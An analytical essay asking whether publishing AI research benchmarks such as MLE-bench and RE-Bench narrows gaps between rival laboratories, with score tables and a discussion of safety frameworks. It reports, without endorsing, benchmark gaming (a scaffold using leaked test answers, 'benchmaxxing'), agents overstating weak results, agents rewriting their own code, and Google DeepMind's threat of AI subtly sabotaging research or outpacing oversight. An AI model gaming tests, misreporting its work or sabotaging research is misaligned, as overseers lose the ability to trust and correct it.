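# AI research benchmarks as shared targets: does publishing them bring rival laboratories to automated AI research together?

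## How a public benchmark could bring rival laboratories level

AI research benchmarks test how well AI systems can do the work of improving AI systems. Evaluators and AI companies have published several since 2024, including MLE-bench, RE-Bench, PaperBench and PostTrainBench. Publishing them lets governments and the public follow how close AI has come to carrying out its own development, and it gives every laboratory the same target. A shared target could speed up all the laboratories, which would not by itself narrow the gaps between them. It could also help the slower ones catch up with the fastest.

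### Terms

"AI R&D" is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable, as defined in *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. The work includes collecting data, devising algorithms and training procedures, designing hardware and building tools for models to use. At most leading companies, research engineers write code, fix bugs and monitor experiments, while research scientists form hypotheses, design the experiments and decide which ideas deserve computing time. AI systems can take over some or all of this work. "Automated AI research" means that they do most or all of it with little human work.

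The systems being tested are agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, to carry out multi-step tasks. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy defines agents by their ability to pursue complex goals with limited supervision.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), a critique of current testing practice, adds to this definition that a research community adopts the set as its common framework for comparing methods. Shared use matters here because a benchmark cannot bring rival laboratories level if only its makers use it.

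### Why a near-tie would matter

Once AI systems do the research, progress may become much faster. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a modelling exercise, estimates about a 60% chance that three or more years of AI progress fit into a single year, and about a 20% chance that ten or more years do. If the pace triples, a laboratory that automates its research six months before its nearest rival will use that lead to make progress that would previously have taken eighteen months.

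A lead of that kind can give a developer time for safety work. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, imagined a developer that needs six months, after the rest of its system works, to build and test the means of controlling it. A developer far ahead can take those months, but one with rivals close behind may lose the lead to a less careful team, and with it any influence over what follows. Similarly, only a developer with some slack can accept a safety measure that makes its system slower or weaker. One of the plans in Greenblatt (2025), *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, depends on such slack, with the leading company using a lead of two to nine months to work on keeping its systems from pursuing unintended goals. According to Scientific American, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote in June 2026 that the world should have the option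 to slow or pause frontier development. A company can use that option alone only if no rival is close behind.

Bostrom noted that close competition makes it harder for one developer to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. *The Polarity Problem*, a paper on whether one dominant AI system or several would be safer, argues that humans are less likely to lose their power if there are several. Bostrom doubted this, because systems of similar design may share a flaw. It is therefore disputed whether a narrower gap between laboratories would be good, which is a separate question from whether benchmarks narrow it.

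### Four premises

The convergence claim is that publishing AI research benchmarks narrows the gap between rival laboratories as they approach automated AI research. It needs four premises:

1. Adoption: laboratories take up the published test.
2. Redirection: taking it up changes what they work on.
3. Catch-up: the change helps followers more than leaders.
4. Relevance: the tested skill is one that automated AI research needs.

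The claim fails if any one of these steps fails. A laboratory can report a score in a launch announcement without changing any of its projects, or it can change its projects and improve only on the test.

The claim that publication brings laboratories level depends on the catch-up premise, unlike the claim that it speeds up AI development overall, which could hold whatever happens to the gap. Bostrom made the same distinction about openness in general. He treated "openness may speed AI development" and openness making the race closer as separate effects, expected the first to be modest, and gave most of his attention to the second.

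In an example with invented numbers, one laboratory is 24 months from automated AI research at its present pace, and its rival is 30 months away.

| Effect of the benchmark | Leader arrives | Follower arrives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | month 24 | month 30 | 6 months |
| Each saves 4 months | month 20 | month 26 | 6 months |
| Both work 20% faster | month 20 | month 25 | 5 months |
| Only the follower works 20% faster | month 24 | month 25 | 1 month |
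| Only the leader works 20% faster | month 20 | month 30 | 10 months |

If a benchmark saves each laboratory four months, both reach automated AI research sooner and the gap between them stays the same. If only the follower speeds up, the two arrive almost together, but the world reaches automated AI research no sooner than it would have without the benchmark. If both work 20% faster, the gap falls from six months to five only because the follower finishes its remaining work faster. When the leader arrives, the follower still has as much work left as it would have had without the benchmark. The lost month matters to anyone who needs calendar time for safety checks, but it is not evidence that the benchmark helps followers catch up. For that, the follower's pace would have to rise by more than the leader's.

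It is unclear whether a public benchmark should help leaders or followers more. Bostrom expected openness to tighten a race because developers who share algorithms and code differ mainly in computing power and data. A benchmark shares much less, since it sets the goal and the scoring but usually leaves the method to the laboratory. A follower with few tests of its own may still benefit from a good one. But a leader has more computing power to use on the tasks, and AI R&D at realistic scale is expensive, as Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) points out. Leading companies can also collect data on frontier research from their daily operations.

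### Four routes from publication to effect

A public benchmark could bring rival laboratories level most directly by becoming a goal. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) draws on earlier scholarship that treats benchmarks as a form of governance, in which rankings set priorities and builders come under social pressure to align with them. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) describes "path dependencies", in which dominant tests reinforce certain research goals and stifle others. The person who opened the LessWrong forum discussion *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea…* objected that a test of machine-learning research is most useful to someone building an AI to do that research, because it shows the builder where to improve.

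A benchmark can also serve as training material. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, needs tasks that can be scored automatically. A laboratory can train its models on the published tasks, which makes their scores unreliable, or write thousands of similar ones. The published tasks may not add much, however. A participant in the LessWrong discussion recalled the argument that a test may cover too small a part of a domain to be much use for training. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, an employee of a frontier company said he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new training environments. A company that can do this has plenty of tasks. A smaller rival might not, and could benefit from a free set with working scoring code.

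A public benchmark can also affect how much money laboratories raise. Companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to reach top scores on tests such as the puzzle set ARC-AGI, according to *Benchmarking is Broken*, which suggests that they expect to gain in reputation. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant said that a benchmark designed to convince sceptics will also convince sceptics who have money to invest. If that money goes to the whole industry, it speeds up the whole industry. It helps a follower catch up only if the follower raises money because it has matched the leader's score.

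The last route is information about where rivals stand. A follower can use a common scale to see that something is possible and roughly how far off it is. The leader can see how large its lead is and may respond by speeding up or slowing down, a choice that formal models of technology races try to capture. For this reason, Bostrom judged the effects of openness about capabilities to be mixed. It helps governments and the public prepare, but in some models it makes the race worse.

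### What would count as evidence

Rival laboratories show that they have adopted a benchmark by reporting scores on it, but they report the same benchmarks less often than the fame of a few suggests. Baack and colleagues collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 model builders highlighted in announcing 139 releases during 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one builder's announcements, and fewer than a quarter appeared in those of three or more. Even the most popular, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in under half of the announcements. An AI research benchmark that several rivals report is therefore unusual. A missing score is weaker evidence that a laboratory doesn't use a benchmark, because the study left out technical papers and model cards (the documents that describe a model's abilities and risks), and companies announce only some of the benchmarks they run internally.

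A company can also report a score on a test without trusting the test or using it to direct its research. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse found that published literature contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. More than 60% of the exam's mentions in the announcements that Baack and colleagues studied came after that finding.

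Showing that a benchmark redirected a laboratory's work requires evidence that its effort changed after publication, such as a new team, a training set modelled on the benchmark, or an internal document that lists the score as a goal. A rising score is weak evidence by itself. Epoch AI finds that results on different benchmarks are highly correlated even across unrelated subjects, so scores on a new test of AI research would probably rise even if no laboratory had paid it any attention. Stronger evidence would be a tested skill that starts to improve faster than related skills soon after the test appears.

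Laboratories' existing plans to automate AI research weaken the claim that public benchmarks steer them toward it. OpenAI has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Dean Ball, in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, calls AI agents that build their own successors a public milestone on the roadmap of every frontier laboratory. Defenders of public benchmarks replied in the LessWrong discussion that these companies also have their own tests, and one thought it extremely unlikely that another public test would significantly affect progress. A benchmark could still change which part of the work a company takes up first, but that claim needs evidence.

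The catch-up premise needs the most evidence. Supporting it requires dated results for the same leader and follower from before and after publication, showing that the follower's pace rose by more. It also requires a way to rule out other causes, such as copied techniques or a purchase of chips, because measured gaps between laboratories reflect all of these at once. Equal gains or a leader pulling away would count against the premise. Scores can also make the follower look closer than it is. Epoch AI raises the possibility that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put their limited resources into a few central domains such as coding and neglect the rest. In the extreme case, known as "benchmaxxing", the score rises while the ability behind it lags. Two laboratories may then have similar scores but be months apart in practice, so a narrowing gap is more convincing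 if it also appears on tasks that neither could have prepared for.

A benchmark's relevance depends on how much of AI R&D it covers. Toner and colleagues arrange the work as a ladder with four rungs: engineering, running experiments, generating ideas and setting research direction. Full automation requires all four, but in January 2026 the group knew of several benchmarks for the first rung, a small number for the second and none for the upper two.

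Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work beyond simpler research tasks. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and further credit for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without help, but both of their papers earned clear rejections, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, presented weak negative results as findings, and responded to criticism by adding caveats when they should have started again. Repeating the test on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same result.

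The sample was only two papers, the graders knew that an AI had written them, and the team planned to repeat the exercise with newer models. The result still bears directly on benchmarks that reward an agent for improving a fixed metric. Such a benchmark can meet the relevance premise for engineering, which is a large part of AI R&D and valuable to any laboratory that automates it. But in August 2026, a high score was poor evidence that an agent could choose a research question or recognise a dead end.

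## MLE-bench: an OpenAI test that a Chinese rival used to present its model

MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in October 2024, tests how well an agent can do machine-learning engineering, the lowest rung of the ladder that Toner and colleagues describe. It consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset. The agent enters each competition alone, and the benchmark ranks its result against the human competitors' results.

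### From competition to agent task

For *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) began with 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions. They discarded community-organised competitions, which Kaggle checks less carefully, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. They kept those that require current engineering skills, have a clear description and use a metric that a computer can calculate locally.

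Each task contains the competition's description, its dataset, grading code and a copy of the human leaderboard. Kaggle often keeps the answers to its test data secret, so the team usually set aside a tenth of the public training data as a new test set. The agent has up to 24 hours on a machine with a single 24-gigabyte graphics processor to train a model, run it on the test data and save the predictions in a file. The agent can use a tool to check the file's format, but the tool gives no score. The agent may not write in predictions from its own knowledge or look up other people's solutions.

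One competition, from 2019, asks for the strength of the magnetic interaction between two atoms in a molecule, which helps chemists work out the molecule's structure. Quantum-mechanical calculations can give the answer, but they take days or weeks per molecule. Kaggle's training data holds 4.66 million examples. Each names a molecule, two of its atoms, the type of interaction and its strength, and separate files give the position of every atom. An agent might calculate the distances between atoms, train a model on them, check it on molecules that it has held back, and try again. The grading code then computes

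score = (1/T) × Σ ln(mean absolute error on type t),

where the sum runs over the T types of interaction and a lower score is better. Halving the error on every type lowers the score by 0.69. Because of the logarithm, a 1% cut in error counts equally for every type, whether its interactions are strong or weak.

The grader finds the place that this score would have earned on the human leaderboard and awards a medal by Kaggle's rules, which depend on the number of teams:

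| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams, plus 0.2% |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams, plus 0.2% |

The main result is the percentage of attempts that win a medal of any colour. A perfect result would be extraordinary for a person, because only nine people had won medals in 75 different competitions when the paper appeared.

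Medals are a coarse measure, however. In a competition to spot cactuses in aerial photographs, 150 teams share a perfect score of 1.0. *MLE-World* (2026), a study of predicting the outcomes of machine-learning experiments, cites a submission that scored 0.99996 there and won no medal. In the same study, one agent won half as many gold medals as another but beat a larger share of the human entries on average.

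### The Lite version

A single run of all 75 competitions takes up to 1,800 hours of processor time. For those without the resources for this, OpenAI recommends MLE-bench Lite, the 22 competitions in which an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, not counting the time to train models. Their datasets total 158 gigabytes, compared with 3.3 terabytes for the full set. Eight of the 22 competitions involve classifying images, for example by dog breed. Others involve taxi fares, insulting comments and whale calls, but none involves training a language model.

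OpenAI lists known faults in five of the Lite tasks. In one, about requests for free pizza, a field in the data reveals the answer. In three others, the human scores are so close together that the best differs little from the median. OpenAI is waiting until a second version to fix the tasks, because changing them now would invalidate the scores already on its leaderboard.

### Why OpenAI published it

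Chan and colleagues warned that agents able to improve their own training code could advance frontier models much faster than human researchers can. Developers might then build models capable of catastrophic harm before learning to secure and control them. The team believed that a model able to solve a large fraction of MLE-bench could probably do many open-ended machine-learning tasks. They released the benchmark's code to support research on agents and to increase "transparency into acceleration risks at research labs". Their ethics statement discusses the danger of capable agents, but not whether a public test might help companies build them.

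OpenAI has also used the benchmark for safety testing. In the system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, its report on the model's abilities and risks, OpenAI included 30 of the benchmark's competitions among its tests of AI self-improvement, an area in which the company has set a safety threshold. It again listed MLE-bench under AI self-improvement when it released GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

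The best agent in the first tests was OpenAI's o1-preview model in AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle competitions. It won medals in 16.9% of attempts overall and in 34.3% of attempts at the 22 easiest competitions. In the same scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 8.7%, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 7.6% and Meta's Llama 3.1 3.0%.

The scaffold mattered as much as the model. GPT-4o's rate fell to 4.4% in one general-purpose scaffold and 0.8% in another. Both tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, while AIDE kept prompting the model for improvements until time ran out.

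OpenAI's leaderboard shows how scores then rose. Its figures for the 2024 runs differ slightly from those in the paper.

| Date | Scaffold | Model | Lite | All 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 35.9% | 17.1% |
| May 2025 | R&D-Agent | o1-preview | 48.2% | 22.4% |
| October 2025 | Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1% | 43.6% |
| December 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 75.8% | 56.4% |
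| December 2025 | Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.8% | 59.6% |
| February 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 80.3% | 61.3% |
| February 2026 | Disarray | several, from three companies | 90.9% | 77.8% |

Disarray's result is not comparable with the rest because its developers reported that it uses leaked test answers. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reached 70.7% in 24 hours and 76.0% in 48 without using leaked answers. Most of that team works at Google, so by November 2026 researchers at one of OpenAI's main rivals were competing on OpenAI's test.

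AIDE grows a tree of candidate programs and refines the promising ones, while their scaffold, Pro² Agent, keeps a list of the problems that may be holding back its score, with possible remedies and its confidence in each. To choose the next experiment, it divides its confidence in a remedy by one plus the number of times it has already worked on that problem, so it tends to move on after repeated failures. It changes one thing at a time and undoes the change if the gain is smaller than it predicted.

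### Scaffolds built for the leaderboard

Better scaffolds account for much of the rise. Famou-Agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro in both October and December 2025, yet its medal rate on the full benchmark rose 16 percentage points. Its developers and their competitors, many of them start-ups or academic groups, worked hard to raise this score. The redirection premise therefore holds for people who build scaffolds, but this doesn't show that any laboratory changed how it trains its models.

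Some of this effort also produces scores that would not carry over to a new problem. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) describes an agent that stores reusable skills as it works. The agent won medals in 77.3% of the Lite competitions after a long campaign, but in only 40.9% when it started without stored skills. In *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026), the developers could see the grades between rounds, and the grades influenced what they built next.

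A shared scaffold could help followers more than leaders, and one experiment offers some support for this. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) tested the same new scaffold on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and on GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model. Compared with the best alternative scaffold for each model, it raised the medal rate on Lite by 4.6 points for Gemini and 16.7 points for GLM-5, bringing both to 81.8%. This fits the catch-up premise, but the test has only 22 tasks, and the model that started higher had less room to improve. Gemini 3 Flash is also a light, fast model, not Google's strongest. Even if the result holds more widely, the scaffold is what helped GLM-5, and the benchmark contributed by giving people a reason to build one.

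### MiniMax's launch of M2.7

The clearest case of a rival model-builder adopting the benchmark came on 18 March 2026, when MiniMax (2026), a Chinese AI company, launched its M2.7 model. The launch post presents M2.7 as "our first model deeply participating in its own evolution" and reports the following medal rates on MLE-bench Lite:

| Model | Developer | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 75.7% |
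| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 71.2% |
| M2.7 | MiniMax | 66.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | Google | 66.6% |

M2.7's figure is the average of three runs, with 24 hours per trial. After every round, the agent wrote itself a note, criticised its result, and used the note and the criticism to plan the next attempt. Its best run won nine gold medals, five silver and one bronze.

The differences between the models are small in absolute terms. Three runs of 22 competitions make 66 attempts, so M2.7 won about 44 medals. If the rivals had the same number of attempts, GPT-5.4 won about 47 and Opus 4.6 about 50. The choice of scaffold can change a score by more than these differences. GPT-5.5 won medals in 68.2% of Lite competitions in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, according to *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*. It won medals in 86.4% in Arbor, which *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree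 Refinement* (2026) introduced. MiniMax's post describes the scaffold it built for M2.7 but not how the rivals' models were run, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how close the models were.

The rest of the post describes how M2.7 helped with its own development. An internal version built a scaffold for MiniMax's researchers. On the reinforcement learning team, a researcher discusses an idea with the agent, which then reviews the literature, launches the experiment, reads the logs and fixes the code. MiniMax estimates that M2.7 handles 30% to 50% of this workflow. In another project, M2.7 spent more than 100 rounds improving a programming scaffold without human help. It analysed failures, edited the code, ran tests and decided whether to keep each change. Its changes included better settings for generating text and a check for agents stuck in a loop. MiniMax reports a 30% improvement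 on its internal evaluation sets.

Those internal sets, not MLE-bench, guided the 100 rounds of improvement. MiniMax introduces the MLE-bench runs separately, as "preliminary exploratory tests" of its longer-term aim of fully autonomous self-improvement, and mentions that the competitions can run on a single graphics processor. The company did put some effort into building a simple scaffold for the test. But nothing in the post suggests that MiniMax chose to automate its research because of the benchmark, or that it trained M2.7 on Kaggle tasks.

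MiniMax used the score for publicity. Its launch chart, reproduced by the technology news site The Decoder, includes MLE-bench Lite among eight benchmarks. With the score, the smaller company could compare its model with those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on a test of AI research that OpenAI had written. This could help MiniMax attract users or investors, though the launch alone is not evidence that it did. A single comparison from March 2026 also cannot show whether MiniMax was catching up.

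Other companies could train agents on Kaggle tasks more directly. MLE-Dojo packages more than 200 Kaggle challenges for both training and testing agents, which could save some work for a laboratory without its own tasks. But Kaggle's competitions were public long before MLE-bench, so MLE-bench added convenient packaging and grading more than new material.

### An agent that rewrote its own code

MiniMax's account of self-improvement includes no outside comparison. Weco AI, the company behind AIDE, ran a more controlled experiment. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let one agent rewrite another's code for eight days. The underlying language models stayed the same, so any gain had to come from the scaffold.

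The process has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent running on Gemini 3 Flash works on a set of AI R&D tasks with a fixed budget. In the outer loop, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 reads the results and proposes a change to the research agent's code. The system keeps the new version only if it gets a higher grade on data the research agent never saw. It accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The accepted changes included a better way of dividing effort between new and existing ideas, and shorter summaries of past attempts.

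Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on MLE-bench Lite, which had played no part in choosing the rewrites. They measured the average share of human entries that each agent beat:

| Agent | Average percentile |
|---|---|
| Starting version | 67.8 |
| Version after 47 steps | 73.0 |
| Final version | 72.2 |
| Weco's own agent, the product of two years of human work | 70.8 |

The 4.4-point gain from start to finish is modest but larger than the statistical error. It is also more convincing than a score on tasks that the developers used to tune the agent. The test was still somewhat familiar, because the tasks that guided the rewrites included other machine-learning engineering problems. With Anthropic's more capable Fable 5 as the underlying model, the improvement on MLE-bench Lite was within the margin of error.

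The team also tested whether the improved agent was better at improving agents, which would let improvements compound. It ran the outer loop three times with the version from step 47 and three times with Weco's own agent. They finished at 0.780 and 0.782, too close to tell apart.

The experiment matters for the convergence claim mainly because both followers and leaders could repeat it. Weco does not train frontier models and used models from Google and Anthropic. A follower with access to similar models and enough money could run the same loop, and a leader could run it with more computing power. Weco used its own set of tasks to guide the loop and MLE-bench to check the result.

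### How far Kaggle resembles frontier research

Kaggle competitions exercise skills that AI laboratories need. Chan and colleagues list preparing large datasets, managing long training runs and finding out why a model performs poorly. But they acknowledge that a competition supplies a clear problem, clean data and a fixed metric, whereas in AI R&D researchers often have to work out the problem and how to measure success. *FML-bench* (2025), which introduces a competing benchmark, argues that MLE-bench puts so much weight on handling data and formatting submissions that it may draw attention away from the understanding of machine learning itself.

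The scale also differs, because a frontier laboratory trains language models on large clusters of processors, while an MLE-bench agent has one processor for a day and often needs much less time. *ScienceFlow* (2026), which describes an agent meant for long research projects, reports medals in 54 of the 75 competitions over three runs. In 35 of those 54, the first medal came within four hours.

In 2024, Chan and colleagues predicted how agents that could solve a "large fraction" of MLE-bench would handle open-ended work. Agents now solve that much of it, so the prediction can be checked. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do the engineering in a research project but chose weak experiments. A laboratory that catches up on MLE-bench has therefore caught up on a useful part of AI R&D, but it may remain well behind in deciding which experiments to run.

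## RE-Bench: a comparison with human researchers used as a safety threshold

RE-Bench compares AI agents with human researchers on seven AI R&D tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published it in November 2024, a month after MLE-bench. METR recruited specialists to attempt the same tasks as the agents under the same conditions, rather than relying on old competition results. Google DeepMind has since used the benchmark to judge when its models need stronger safeguards. A test used this way might lead rival laboratories to become careful at the same point, which is different from making them equally capable.

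### Seven tasks on one scale

Each task begins with code that works slowly or badly. The person or agent receives the code, a computer and a program that calculates the score, and tries to improve the score before time runs out.

| Task | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Make a script that trains a language model run faster without changing its result |
| Optimize a Kernel | Write fast low-level code for a calculation on a graphics processor |
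| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model whose table of word representations has been scrambled |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Use small training runs to predict the best settings for a much larger one |
| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a language model without using division or exponentials |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Train a small, old model to answer questions |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Build a scaffold that helps GPT-3.5 solve programming problems |

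Participants can check their score as they work on every task except the Scaling Law Experiment. Its score stays hidden until the end, so repeated guessing doesn't help.

The raw scores come in different units, such as running time or the percentage of problems solved. METR puts them on one scale with the formula

normalised score = (s − s_start) / (s_ref − s_start),

where s is the raw score of the submitted solution, s_start is that of the starting code and s_ref is that of a strong reference solution written by an expert. Leaving the code unchanged therefore earns 0 and matching the reference earns 1. A solution better than the reference scores above 1.

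Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives figures for Optimize LLM Foundry that can go through the formula. The starting script took 300 seconds, the human reference solution took 94 and Gemini's took 47. METR defines the raw score in this task as the logarithm of the running time, so the three raw scores are 5.70, 4.54 and 3.85. Gemini's normalised score is

(3.85 − 5.70) / (4.54 − 5.70) ≈ 1.60.

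Because the score uses the logarithm of the running time, each halving of that time adds about 0.60, whether it saves 150 seconds or 15. If the formula used plain seconds, the same result would score 1.23. The model card describes the result as double the human baseline, which is true of the speed but matches neither normalised score. Readers comparing two laboratories' results need to know which of these measures each one used.

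### Humans and agents in 2024

In *RE-Bench*, Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected 71 eight-hour attempts at its tasks from 61 human experts. The experts improved on the starting code in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%.

The strongest agents at the time ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview. The team compared them with the experts at equal total time per task. A participant could split that time across several attempts, and only the best one counted.

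| Total time per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the humans |
| 8 hours | The humans were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The humans scored twice as high as the best agent |

The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, and at much lower cost, so they did well when time was short, but the humans gained more from additional hours. One agent wrote GPU code that ran faster than any of the experts' code.

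Counting only the best attempt favors a fast but unreliable worker. If an agent has a 10% chance of finding a good solution in any one attempt, its chance of finding at least one in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. Scoring this way is fair for research in which the agent can measure its own success, because it can discard its failures. It is a weaker test of work in which nobody can tell right away which attempt was good.

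### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a version of the 32-hour test that the company ran on its own models. The company left out the GPT-2 and Rust tasks, which need internet access. On each of the other five, the agent made 24 attempts of up to two hours. The evaluators repeatedly drew random samples of 16 attempts, totaling up to 32 hours, and took the best score in each sample. For the Scaling Law Experiment they took the average instead, because the agent cannot see its scores on that task and so cannot pick out its best attempt.

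Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04 by this method in November 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 in February 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran in Deep Think mode, which lets a model reason for longer, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. In 2024, the best agents scored only half as high as the human experts with 32 hours. Google's agents now beat the reference solution on average across the five tasks, which the experts did in only a quarter of their eight-hour attempts. But a group of experts with 32 hours would do better than one expert with eight, so these figures don't show whether the agents lead, or by how much.

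METR also includes the RE-Bench tasks in the larger set from which it calculates time horizons. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page uses the run logs from that work to report how often attempts at the seven tasks succeeded under METR's scoring. The table below adds each model's release date.

| Model | Developer | Released | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | September 2024 | 1% |
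| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 5% |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 19% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 44% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 38% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | November 2025 | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | 62% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | February 2026 | 25% |
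| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | 97% |

Gemini 3 Pro passes only about a third of these attempts but slightly exceeds the human reference in Google DeepMind's test. The results differ because the first counts every attempt, while DeepMind's test mostly counts the best of 16, and because the two use different sets of tasks. A laboratory could honestly describe the same model as beating the human reference or as failing most of the time.

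These success rates show no sign of the leading laboratories converging on RE-Bench. Fifteen months after its publication, Anthropic's newest model had a success rate of 97%, OpenAI's had 25%, and the best Chinese model in the data had about 5%. The rates are imprecise because there are only seven tasks and a limited number of runs per model, so OpenAI's fall from 38% to 25% is weak evidence of a real decline. The difference between 25% and 97% is too large to dismiss as imprecision. But nobody knows how far apart the companies would have been without the benchmark, so we can't tell from the table whether publishing it helped the laboratories that were behind.

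Opus 4.6 also came close to the maximum score on the pass/fail version of the test, so a later model could be much better at AI R&D and score only three points higher. The normalised scores have no such maximum, at least in the speed tasks, where a solution can always be a little faster.

### Google DeepMind's use of the benchmark

In May 2024, six months before RE-Bench existed, Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for handling severe risks from its models. That version already covered AI R&D, which the company calls machine learning R&D. METR's benchmark therefore gave the company a way to measure something it had already decided to monitor.

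The Gemini 3 Pro report lists four ways in which AI that does AI R&D could cause harm. Malicious actors could use it to develop dangerous abilities. A company could depend on an untrustworthy AI system that subtly sabotages its research. Progress could become too fast for people to oversee and govern. Large differences in how far organisations have automated their research could destabilise international relations or concentrate economic power. The first three harms, unlike the fourth, could arise however close rivals are to each other.

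Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the version of April 2026, defines two critical levels for AI R&D:

- A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has sped up AI progress substantially beyond the historical rate.
- A model reaches the automation level if it can fully replace any team of Google researchers working on AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost.

For each, the framework recommends a level of protection against theft of the model, on a scale devised by the American research institute RAND. For acceleration it recommends level 3, which may include measures to stop any one person from gaining access alone. For automation it recommends level 4, with further isolation of the model and stronger data-centre security. The company reasons that a thief with enough computing power could use such a model to quickly develop much more powerful ones. It accepts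 that the protection may slow innovation.

RE-Bench provides an early warning. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold far enough below each critical level that, if a model is under the threshold, no successor should pass the critical level before the next round of tests. A model that crosses the alert threshold gets a closer assessment and a response plan. RE-Bench's tasks are a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a model that does poorly on them is unlikely to speed up AI progress much. But a high score would not prove that a model could do so, because an agent can be a good engineer and a poor researcher, as Kirgis and colleagues found.

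The company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was "substantially below" the alert threshold and that Gemini 3.1 Pro was also below it. The threshold must therefore be above 1.27, well beyond the expert reference solution. This is defensible if replacing a research team takes far more than these five tasks measure. But the original reasoning depended on scores being low, which 1.27 is not. Higher scores make the benchmark less useful for ruling out the danger, without making it any better at confirming it.

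The warning could also come late, because it depends on ability rising gradually from one round of tests to the next. Anthropic's success rate on RE-Bench went from 62% to 97% between two models released less than three months apart. Google's models may not jump like that, and the framework lets the company test more often or move the threshold if progress is fast. It also lets Google move the threshold after a model has crossed it, if the company judges that the risk remains acceptable and the critical level is still far off.

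A company has less reason to seek a high score on a benchmark when it uses the benchmark as a safety threshold than when it competes on it, since a low score lets the launch go ahead. The developers of MLE-bench agents, who were competing, spent months building scaffolds to raise their scores. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on RE-Bench using METR's 2024 scaffold with minimal changes. The model would probably have scored higher with a scaffold built for the task, but it is unknown whether it would have reached the threshold.

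Google's gains on RE-Bench also look more like a by-product of general progress than a sign that the benchmark redirected its training. Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two of the five tasks and about the same on the other three. Training aimed at RE-Bench would probably have raised scores more evenly, although a comparison of two model generations is weak evidence.

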